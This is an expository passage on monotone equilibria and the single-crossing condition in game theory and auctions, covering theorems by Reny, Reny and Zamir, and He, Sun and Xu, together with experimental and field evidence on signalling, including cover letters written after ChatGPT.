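Athey and McAdams both had to show that each player's monotone best replies form a convex set. Reny avoids this step by using a fixed-point theorem by Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery, which only requires the set to be *contractible*. A set is contractible if it can be shrunk continuously to a single point without leaving the set. A plus sign is contractible, because its arms can retract to the centre, but it is not convex.

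Sets of best replies are contractible because a strategy is a best reply whenever almost every type's action is optimal for that type. If some types follow one best reply and the rest follow another, the combined strategy is therefore also a best reply.

The two best replies from the last section, one with jump points at 0.2 and 0.4 and the other with jump points at 0.6 and 0.8, can be combined using a cutoff. Types above the cutoff follow the first reply, which is the higher of the two, and types below it follow the second. As the cutoff moves from 1 down to 0, the combined strategy changes gradually from the second reply to the first and stays monotone throughout. At a cutoff of 0.5, types below the cutoff play the low action and types above it play the high one. No type plays the middle action, so it need not be optimal for any type. Averaging the jump points would instead give the middle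 action to types between 0.4 and 0.6, and showing that this was optimal for them required single crossing.

When types are atomless, payoffs are continuous and actions are one-dimensional, Reny's theorem requires only one further assumption, that each player has at least one monotone best reply whenever the opponents use monotone strategies. If actions have several components, the theorem also requires that whenever two monotone strategies are best replies, the strategy that takes the higher of their values in each component is a best reply too.

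Single crossing therefore has a smaller role, as one way to show that a monotone best reply exists. Half of the property is enough, namely that if a type weakly prefers the higher of two actions, every higher type does too. Monotone best replies can exist even when this half fails.

Reny's method also allows a different ranking of types, which helps when bidders are risk-averse. Suppose an auction sells two identical units, each at the highest losing bid. A bidder values the first unit at 29 and the second at 27, and their utility is the square root of their surplus. A high bid for the second unit would win them both units at 20 each, for a surplus of 16. A low bid would win them only one, at a price equally likely to be 4 or 20, for a surplus of 25 or 9. Both bids give an expected utility of 4.

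If the first unit is instead worth 40 to them, the high bid brings a surplus of 27, and the low bid brings 36 or 20. Expected utility is now 5.20 from the high bid and 5.24 from the low one. A bidder who values the first unit more minds the gamble less and so bids less for the second unit, which violates single crossing. Reny therefore counts a type as higher only if any rise in the value of the first unit comes with a large enough rise in the value of the second. Under this order, a monotone equilibrium exists when bidders' information is independent.

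These theorems mainly cover games in which everyone moves at once. Jeffrey Mensch has extended results of this kind to dynamic games, in which players also learn from each other's earlier actions.

### Two ways that first-price auctions violate the condition

In *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, Reny and Zamir (2004) show that Athey's condition can fail in auctions where bidders' values may depend on one another's signals, even if the signals are affiliated.

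In both examples, each of three bidders has a signal that is either low or high. Bidder 2's signal is high with probability 1/2, whatever the others' signals are. Bidder 3's signal is high with probability 1/2 if bidder 1's is low, and with probability 2/3 if bidder 1's is high. Bidder 1's value for the object depends only on the other two bidders' signals.

- In the first example, the object is worth 1 to bidder 1 if both of the others' signals are low, 2 if only bidder 3's is high, 8 if only bidder 2's is high and 9 if both are. The others bid less than 5 with a low signal and between 5 and 6 with a high one.
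- In the second, the object is worth 336 to bidder 1 if bidder 2's signal is high, and nothing otherwise. The others bid 0 with a low signal and 120 with a high one, so a bid of 120 often ties.

| Example | Bidder 1's bid | Expected payoff with a low signal | Expected payoff with a high signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | −1 | −0.83 |
| First | 5 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Second | 167 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 120 | 0 | 2 |

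With a low signal, bidder 1 is indifferent between the bids in the first example and prefers the higher one in the second. With a high signal, bidder 1 strictly prefers the lower bid in both examples.

In the first example, a bid of 5 wins only when the object is worth 1. A high signal makes this bad outcome less likely, because bidder 3 is then more likely to outbid bidder 1. In the second example, bidder 3 sometimes wins a tie for a worthless object, which spares bidder 1 the loss. A high signal makes such ties more common. It reduces bidder 1's expected loss on worthless objects from 45 to 40, but reduces the expected gain on valuable ones only from 45 to 42.

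Reny and Zamir prove that single crossing can fail only if one of the two bids sometimes ties for the win or the lower bid loses money on average. Suppose neither happens. A higher signal for the bidder makes high signals for the others more likely, and so makes it more likely that only the higher bid would win. If both bids would win, raising the bid just costs the bidder the difference between them. If only the higher bid would win, raising the bid gains the bidder the object's value minus the higher bid. The second case is better for the bidder on average, because the object is worth at least the lower bid on average when both bids would win, and at least as much when the others' signals are higher.

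To rule out ties, Reny and Zamir first give each bidder a separate list of permitted bids. One bidder might bid only even numbers of cents and another only odd numbers. Every bidder can also stay out, so a best reply never loses money. Best replies then rise with the signal, and Athey's fixed-point argument applies. As the permitted bids get closer together, the equilibria approach an equilibrium of the auction with unrestricted bids.

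The resulting theorem covers three or more dissimilar bidders with affiliated signals and interdependent values. Earlier results required two bidders, identical bidders, independent signals, or purely private or purely common values.

### Auctions in which better news lowers the bid

Two more examples suggest that this theorem does not extend much further. In the first, bidder 1 values a contract at 6 and sees a public report on demand in the market where its two rivals compete. The rivals have identical values for the contract and know it, so competition drives each to bid that value.

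If the report is bad, the rivals' common bid is equally likely to fall between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. Bidder 1 then bids 3 and wins for certain, for an expected payoff of 3, compared with 2.5 from bidding 1. If the report is good, the rivals bid 7 whenever they would otherwise have bid between 2 and 3. Bidder 1 can't profitably beat a bid of 7, and so bids 1. Bidder 1's bid therefore falls when one component of the signal rises. Reny and Zamir call the example only suggestive, because it uses discrete and perfectly correlated signals, which their theorem excludes. They conjecture that similar examples with smooth distributions also lack a monotone equilibrium.

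The other example is a *second-price auction*, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidder 1's signal is 1 or 2, and bidder 2's signal is 0 or 4. Bidder 1's value is the sum of the two signals, and bidder 2's value is their own signal. Bidder 3's value is 0 when bidder 1's signal is 1, and 3 when it is 2. Bidders 2 and 3 know their own values and bid them, since any other bid could only hurt them.

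With a signal of 1, bidder 1 always values the object at 1 more than the rivals' highest bid, and so bids more than 4 to be sure of winning. With a signal of 2, winning would mean paying 3 for an object worth 2 if bidder 2's signal is 0, and paying 4 for an object worth 6 otherwise. If bidder 2's signal is 0 four times in five, winning every time would lose bidder 1 an average of 0.4. Bidder 1 therefore bids less than 3 with this higher signal, and never wins. Reny and Zamir note that smoothing this example brings it within the assumptions of their theorem, so the theorem fails for second-price auctions if one excludes equilibria with dominated bids.

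### When there is only one equilibrium

Mason and Valentinyi's conditions, described in the last section, guarantee that there is only one equilibrium and that it is monotone. In brief, a player's gain from a higher action must depend more on the player's own type (at a rate of at least φ₁) than on the opponents' strategies (at a rate of at most φ₂).

The data-format game shows why this works. Suppose now that the two firms' types are independent and that the new format is worth an extra kθ to a firm of type θ. If the other firm adopts the new format when its type exceeds x, the gain from adopting it is

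(1 − x) − x + kθ = 1 − 2x + kθ,

so φ₁ = k and φ₂ = 2. If x moves by 0.1, the gain changes by 0.2, and a change of 0.2/k in the firm's own type offsets this. With k = 4, the firm's own cutoff thus moves by at most 0.05. If there were two equilibria, each firm's cutoffs in them would have to be closer together than the other firm's, which is impossible. With k = 0.1, by contrast, the firms may both always choose the new format or both always choose the old one.

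Mason and Valentinyi trace the result to three features of a game: a player's own type matters a lot, the opponents' actions matter little, and a player's type reveals little about the opponents' types. In *global games*, by contrast, players see slightly different signals of the same underlying state and want to act alike, and uniqueness requires their information to be almost the same. Mason and Valentinyi's approach needs large differences between players, but it does not require actions to be complements, and it allows types to be negatively correlated. Liu and Pei's theorems also show that every equilibrium is monotone, but they apply to signalling games and do not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique.

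### A monotone equilibrium with a senseless bid

He, Sun and Xu point out in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (2026) that a monotone equilibrium can be implausible. Suppose bidder 1's value in a first-price auction is between 0 and 5, bidder 2's is between 7 and 8, and bids must be whole numbers. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6. Bidder 1 loses nothing by bidding 5 because it never wins, and its bid keeps bidder 2 from bidding less than 6. The equilibrium is trivially monotone because neither bid varies with the bidder's value.

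But a bid of 5 is *weakly dominated* by a bid of 0. It never does better, and it does worse if bidder 2 bids very little. An equilibrium is *admissible* if almost no type uses a weakly dominated action. He and colleagues construct a game that is covered by the existence theorems but has no admissible monotone equilibrium.

In that game, each action has two components, each of which is 0 or 1, and payoffs do not depend on types. Player 1's only undominated actions are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Neither is higher than the other, so an admissible monotone strategy must use the same one for every type. Best replies then go round in a circle:

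1. If player 1 chooses (0, 1), player 2 prefers (0, 1).
2. Player 1 then prefers (1, 0).
3. Player 2 then prefers (0, 0).
4. Player 1 then prefers (0, 1) again.

The game satisfies McAdams's conditions and has a monotone equilibrium, but only because player 1 can use the dominated actions (0, 0) and (1, 1).

### When small mistakes destroy monotonicity

He and colleagues also apply a stricter test, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. An equilibrium is *perfect* if each player's action remains optimal when opponents make every possible mistake with some small probability. This has to hold for at least one pattern of increasingly rare mistakes, not for all of them. In games with finitely many actions, the test rules out weakly dominated actions.

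Their second example shows that single crossing does not guarantee a perfect monotone equilibrium, even if each player has only two actions. The players' types, t₁ and t₂, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Player 1's gain from choosing action 2 instead of action 1 is

- −5/24 − t₂/6 + t₁/6 if player 2 chooses action 1;
- 3/2 + t₂/2 − 7t₁/6 if player 2 chooses action 2.

The gain thus rises slowly with player 1's type in the first case and falls quickly in the second. If player 2 chooses action 2 when t₂ is above a cutoff x, player 1's expected gain is

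(7/4 − 2x)(1 + x/6 − 2t₁/3).

The second factor is always positive, so the sign of the gain depends only on x. All types of player 1 prefer action 2 if x is below 7/8, all prefer action 1 if x is above it, and all are indifferent if x equals 7/8. Single crossing therefore holds, although the gain falls with type when x is below 7/8.

In the only monotone equilibrium, player 2's cutoff is 7/8 and player 1's is 4/5. Player 1's higher types choose action 2 and the lower types choose action 1 only because every type is indifferent between the two actions.

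Mistakes by player 2 upset this balance. If every type of player 2 chooses the wrong action one per cent of the time, all types of player 1 strictly prefer action 2. If types below the cutoff err one per cent of the time and types above it five per cent, player 1's gain from choosing action 2 over action 1 is about 0.0029 − 0.0033t₁. Types below 0.875 then prefer action 2 and higher types prefer action 1, which is the reverse of a monotone strategy. Other mistakes can make all types prefer action 1, but no pattern of mistakes makes only the high types prefer action 2. The game has a perfect equilibrium, but no monotone one.

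He and colleagues restore existence by replacing single crossing with increasing differences and quasi-supermodularity with supermodularity. These conditions again need to hold only when opponents play monotone strategies. With finitely many actions, the game then has a perfect monotone equilibrium. When actions are one-dimensional, supermodularity in the player's own action holds automatically, so only increasing differences need checking.

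Increasing differences still hold when opponents make mistakes, because they are preserved under addition. An opponent who sometimes picks a fixed action by mistake, whatever their type, in effect mixes the intended strategy with constant strategies, which are also monotone. The player's expected gain is then a weighted average of gains that never fall with type. A weighted average of gains that have only single crossing may not have it, as in Quah and Strulovici's problem.

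Games with supermodular payoffs and affiliated types, which Athey's Theorem 3 covers, meet the stronger requirements. He et al. also prove existence for first-price auctions, all-pay auctions and price competition with a continuum of actions, treating the jumps in payoffs separately.

### Finding an equilibrium

Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, examine auctions in which bidders' values are correlated in other ways. Suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to be (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) or (1, 0), bids are multiples of 0.1 and nobody bids more than their value. A bidder with a value of 1 knows the other's value is 0, and so wins with a bid of 0.1. In a monotone equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 1/2 could then bid no more than 0.1. But this bidder knows the other's value is also 1/2. If both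 bid 0.1, each expects a profit of 0.2, and either could get 0.3 by bidding 0.2 instead.

This auction has no monotone equilibrium, even if bidders randomise. It does have a non-monotone equilibrium, in which bidders with a value of 1/2 bid 0.4 and bidders with a value of 1 bid 0.1. Bidders with higher values expect weaker competition in this auction, whereas under affiliation they would expect stronger competition.

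Without affiliation, it can be hard even to tell whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that, for finitely many possible values and bids, this problem is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. They turn any formula of true-or-false statements into an auction in which certain bids stand for "true" and "false". The auction has a pure-strategy equilibrium exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. The problem remains NP-hard for approximate equilibria if the permitted error is small enough.

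Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that a monotone equilibrium always exists with affiliated values, although bidders may have to randomise if there are only finitely many values. Athey's result does not cover all these auctions, because single crossing can fail when some combinations of values are impossible. For example, a bidder with a value of 5/16 may strictly prefer a bid of 1/4 to a bid of 0, while one with a value of 7/16 is indifferent between them because their rival is certain to bid 1/2 and both bids would lose. The proof uses only the weak half of the property, which still holds.

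Monotonicity also makes an equilibrium easier to find, because a short list of jump points describes each bidder's strategy even when values vary continuously. For affiliated values, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give algorithms that find a monotone equilibrium to within any fixed error in polynomial time. The algorithms require either a fixed number of bidders or symmetric bidders, so they do not cover auctions with many dissimilar bidders.

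## Do people's signals follow the predicted order?

Educated workers tend to earn more, as Spence's theory predicts, but this could happen without any signalling. Suppose every worker starts with a productivity of 1, and a random half of them take a course that raises it to 2. Employers then pay 1 to workers without the course and 2 to workers with it, as in Spence's separating equilibrium, although the workers did not differ beforehand. Telling the two explanations apart requires a measure of ability from before the course, or a setting where education cannot change productivity. Experimenters can create such a setting by assigning both productivity and costs.

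### Job markets in the laboratory

In *Job-market signaling and screening*, Kübler, Müller and Normann (2008) divided 126 participants into small markets with one worker and two or three employers. The worker's productivity was 10 or 50 with equal probability. Investing in education cost a low-productivity worker 45 and a high-productivity worker 9. Employers saw whether the worker had invested, but not the worker's productivity, and the highest bidder hired the worker. Each session lasted 48 rounds, with new groups in every round, and participants took turns as worker and employer.

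If education raises the wage by between 9 and 45, only high types gain from investing in it. In the separating equilibrium, high types invest and earn 50, while low types don't invest and earn 10. In the pooling equilibrium, nobody invests and everyone earns 30, but the intuitive criterion rules out this equilibrium. In a screening version of the game, where employers set both wages first, separation is the only equilibrium.

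| Game | Low types who invest | High types who invest | Low types, final rounds | High types, final rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling, two employers | 10% | 60% | 0% | 65% |
| Signalling, three employers | 11% | 72% | 8% | 83% |
| Screening, two employers | 14% | 68% | 15% | 92% |
| Screening, three employers | 7% | 49% | 0% | 62% |

High types invested five to seven times as often as low types, and the difference was significant in all four games. But the theory also predicts that if low types ever invest, high types always do. If we drew one worker of each type at random from the signalling game with two employers, the rates in the table imply that only the high type would invest 54 per cent of the time and only the low type 4 per cent of the time. Otherwise, they would make the same choice.

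Single crossing held despite these reversals, since the experimenters had set the costs. The proof also assumes that all types face the same wages and choose optimally. In the signalling games, workers had to guess what employers would pay, and their guesses could differ. In the screening games, they saw the wages first, and about 90 per cent of their choices were the best available. Of the 81 mistakes, 70 were failures to invest when investing would have paid.

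Wages fitted the theory less well. In the final rounds of the signalling game with two employers, every worker who invested was a high type, yet employers paid them only 29 on average instead of the predicted 50. With three employers, the average was 41. Kübler and colleagues suggest that early experience had a lasting effect. At first, some low types invested and employers paid little extra for education, so some high types learned not to invest. In the first rounds of the two signalling games, investing raised the wage by only about 6 and 1, less than it cost even a high type. By the end, the raises were about 16 and 21, enough to make investing worthwhile for high types but not for low types.

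Kübler and colleagues measured how often play separated by classifying each worker's result in the final rounds. They counted a result as separating if a low type did not invest and earned less than 20, or if a high type invested and earned at least 40. They counted it as pooling if a worker of either type did not invest and earned between 20 and 40.

| Game | Separating | Pooling | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
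| Signalling, two employers | 53% | 4% | 43% |
| Signalling, three employers | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Screening, two employers | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| Screening, three employers | 39% | 50% | 11% |

Even 53 per cent is an overstatement, because almost all of those results came from low types who earned little without education. Screening produced fewer separating results than signalling, although separation is the only equilibrium in the screening games. This was mainly because employers in those games paid workers without education more than employers in the signalling games did, which moved many low types into the pooling category.

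Kübler and colleagues note that earlier signalling experiments also found incomplete separation. Their design has only two types, so it cannot show whether lower and higher types pool while a type between them sends a different signal. Testing this requires at least three types, as in the countersignalling experiment.

### Equal splits as a pool

Bernheim's theory of conformity predicts that people with middling tastes will pool. In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) study a pool in the middle of the range of actions but containing the highest types. One participant, the dictator, divides $20 with a partner, who has no say. A dictator's type is how much they care about fairness, and their signal is the amount they give. All dictators want others to think they are fair.

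Single crossing fails at the equal split. Suppose a dictator's payoff falls by the amount given plus t times the squared gap between the gift and $10, where t is the dictator's type and fairer dictators have a higher t. Raising the gift from $8 to $9 reduces the squared gap from 4 to 1, so the payoff falls by 1 − 3t. Raising it from $11 to $12 increases the squared gap from 1 to 4, so the payoff falls by 1 + 3t. Giving another dollar therefore lowers fairer dictators' payoffs by less than other dictators' when the gift is below $10, but by more when it is above $10.

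An equal split therefore works like a cap on the signal. Dictators who care less about fairness separate by giving different amounts below $10. The fairest can't signal more fairness by giving more than $10, so they pool at exactly that amount. As with a cap, nobody gives slightly less than $10.

The experimenters could not observe how much each dictator cared about fairness, so they varied how much a gift revealed about it. With a known probability, chance replaced the dictator's decision with one of two equally likely gifts, $0 or $20 in one group and $1 or $19 in the other. Everyone in the room learned what each dictator's partner received, but not whether the dictator had chosen it. A selfish dictator could therefore give the smaller amount and let others think chance had chosen it. The theory predicts a second pool at that amount. As chance intervenes more often, this pool should grow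 and the pool at $10 should shrink.

The participants were 120 students, and the analysis covers 59 pairs. When there was no chance of intervention, 57 per cent of dictators in the first group and 69 per cent in the second split the money equally. In the second group, as the probability of intervention rose to 75 per cent, the share giving $10 fell from 69 to 34 per cent and the share giving $1 rose from 3 to 48 per cent. In the first group, the second pool formed at $0, and nobody gave $1. Across both groups, the changes were statistically significant up to a probability of 50 per cent but not beyond. Only 5 of 273 choices gave the partner more than half.

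The desire to look fair explains why the smaller pool moved from $0 to $1 when the gift that chance could impose changed, which a taste for fairness alone would not. The results fit the basic model less well at the bottom of the range, where 30 per cent of the first group and 17 per cent of the second kept everything even when chance never intervened. The model predicts no such cluster, although Andreoni and Bernheim point out that one could arise if some people do not care about their image.

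The evidence that fairer people gave more is less direct. It comes from a questionnaire participants answered after making their choices, and the motives they reported matched their behaviour as the theory predicts.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

These experiments cannot show whether real signals are easier for able people to send. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) study one real signal, the short letters that programmers write to apply for jobs on Freelancer.com. These letters suddenly became easier to write after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the platform added its own tool for writing applications in April 2023. The study's data cover about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

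Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each letter fitted the job post, on a scale from 0 to 18. They gave extra weight to signs that the applicant had read the post, but gave no credit for these signs if the letter was nearly identical to another by the same applicant. They measured effort as the time between an applicant's first click on the post and the application. This time averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

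Before ChatGPT, letters reflected applicants' effort, and effort predicted good work. When the same applicant spent twice as long on an application, the letter scored about 0.4 points higher. Among applicants who got the job, spending twice as long was associated with about a 3.5 percentage point higher chance of completing it with a five-star rating. Employers responded to the letters.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
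|---|---|---|
| Average score of a letter | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a better letter (by one standard deviation) | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

Effort still predicted good work in the later period, but letters were no longer a reliable sign of effort. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer had lower scores. Signalling theory would predict this when everyone can send a signal with almost no effort.

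### Did able workers find writing easier?

The data do not directly show that writing cost able programmers less. Galdin and Silbert assume it in the model they fit to the period before ChatGPT, where effort e costs a worker of ability a

e² / (2 exp(a)).

The marginal cost of effort, e/exp(a), falls as ability a rises, so the Spence–Mirrlees condition holds by construction. The estimate of ability then comes from effort. Suppose two applicants would gain equally from a little more effort, but one puts in twice as much as the other. Each stops where the marginal cost equals the gain, so exp(a) must be twice as large for the applicant who puts in more, which makes that applicant's estimated ability higher.

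Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between a letter's score and ability. This measures how well letters revealed ability in the model's sense, but it cannot test whether better programmers found writing easier. The link between effort and five-star ratings provides some independent support, since the ratings do not come from the model. But the link could also arise, for example, because reading a job post carefully helps a worker understand the task, just as education may raise productivity.

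Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, find that a job platform's AI tool improved weaker writers' cover letters more than stronger writers'. This suggests that skilled writers had an advantage before the tool was introduced, though they were not necessarily better at the jobs.

Galdin and Silbert also estimate how ability relates to another cost, the lowest payment a worker would accept for the job. The correlation is 0.19, so abler workers tend to need somewhat higher pay. In their simulation of the market before ChatGPT with letters removed and everything else unchanged, employers rely more on price. This favours workers who accept lower pay and who, because of this correlation, are less able on average.

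In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fall by 5 per cent. Workers are about 4 per cent worse off in total, even though they no longer spend time on letters. Employers gain slightly because the lower wages more than make up for hiring less able workers.

These changes in hiring by ability are simulated, not observed. The simulation isolates the loss of signalling from other changes in the real market, such as the rise in average applications per job from 29 to 63. It may overstate the loss because it removes all information from letters, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight.

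### Testing monotone replies without a payoff formula

A researcher can also test single crossing without assuming a formula for payoffs. In *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023) develop such a test for games in which players respond to each other, and apply it to airlines' decisions to enter markets. They explain the method with an invented example in which two firms decide whether to enter each of many markets. Either of two improvements, A and B, can make entry more attractive to firm 2. The outcomes per twelve markets are as follows.

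| Outcome | No improvement | Improvement A | Improvement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm enters | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Only firm 1 enters | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only firm 2 enters | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Both firms enter | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Single crossing here means that a firm willing to enter remains willing if its own conditions improve or its rival stays out.

1. List every pattern of behaviour that a market could show across the three situations. With four possible outcomes in each, there are 4³ = 64 patterns. Keep only those that could be equilibria under single crossing. If both firms enter without an improvement, for example, both must also enter with one, because firm 2 is now even more willing to enter and firm 1 was already willing to enter alongside it.
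2. Check whether some mixture of the remaining patterns reproduces the observed shares.

The example passes the test. Improvement A could bring firm 2 into two of the three empty markets and one of the four where firm 1 was alone. Improvement B could bring it into one of the empty markets and two of those where firm 1 was alone. The data would fail the test if, for example, an improvement reduced the number of markets that both firms entered.

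A common type of formula, in which each improvement adds a fixed amount to firm 2's profit in every market, would not fit the same data. Under this formula, the improvement that added more would have the larger effect both on markets where firm 1 always enters and on markets where it never does. But B adds more markets with both firms, while A removes more markets with neither. A researcher who used this formula might wrongly reject single crossing because of the poor fit.

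The test also assumes that firms play a pure-strategy equilibrium and, unlike the players in Athey's theorem, know each other's profits. Unobserved differences between markets must follow the same distribution in all three situations. If improvements mostly occurred in markets that were unattractive for other reasons, the data could fail the test even if every firm's payoffs satisfied single crossing.

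Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If payoffs could take any form, some mixture of the 64 patterns would reproduce any set of shares, so data that pass are also compatible with payoffs that violate single crossing.
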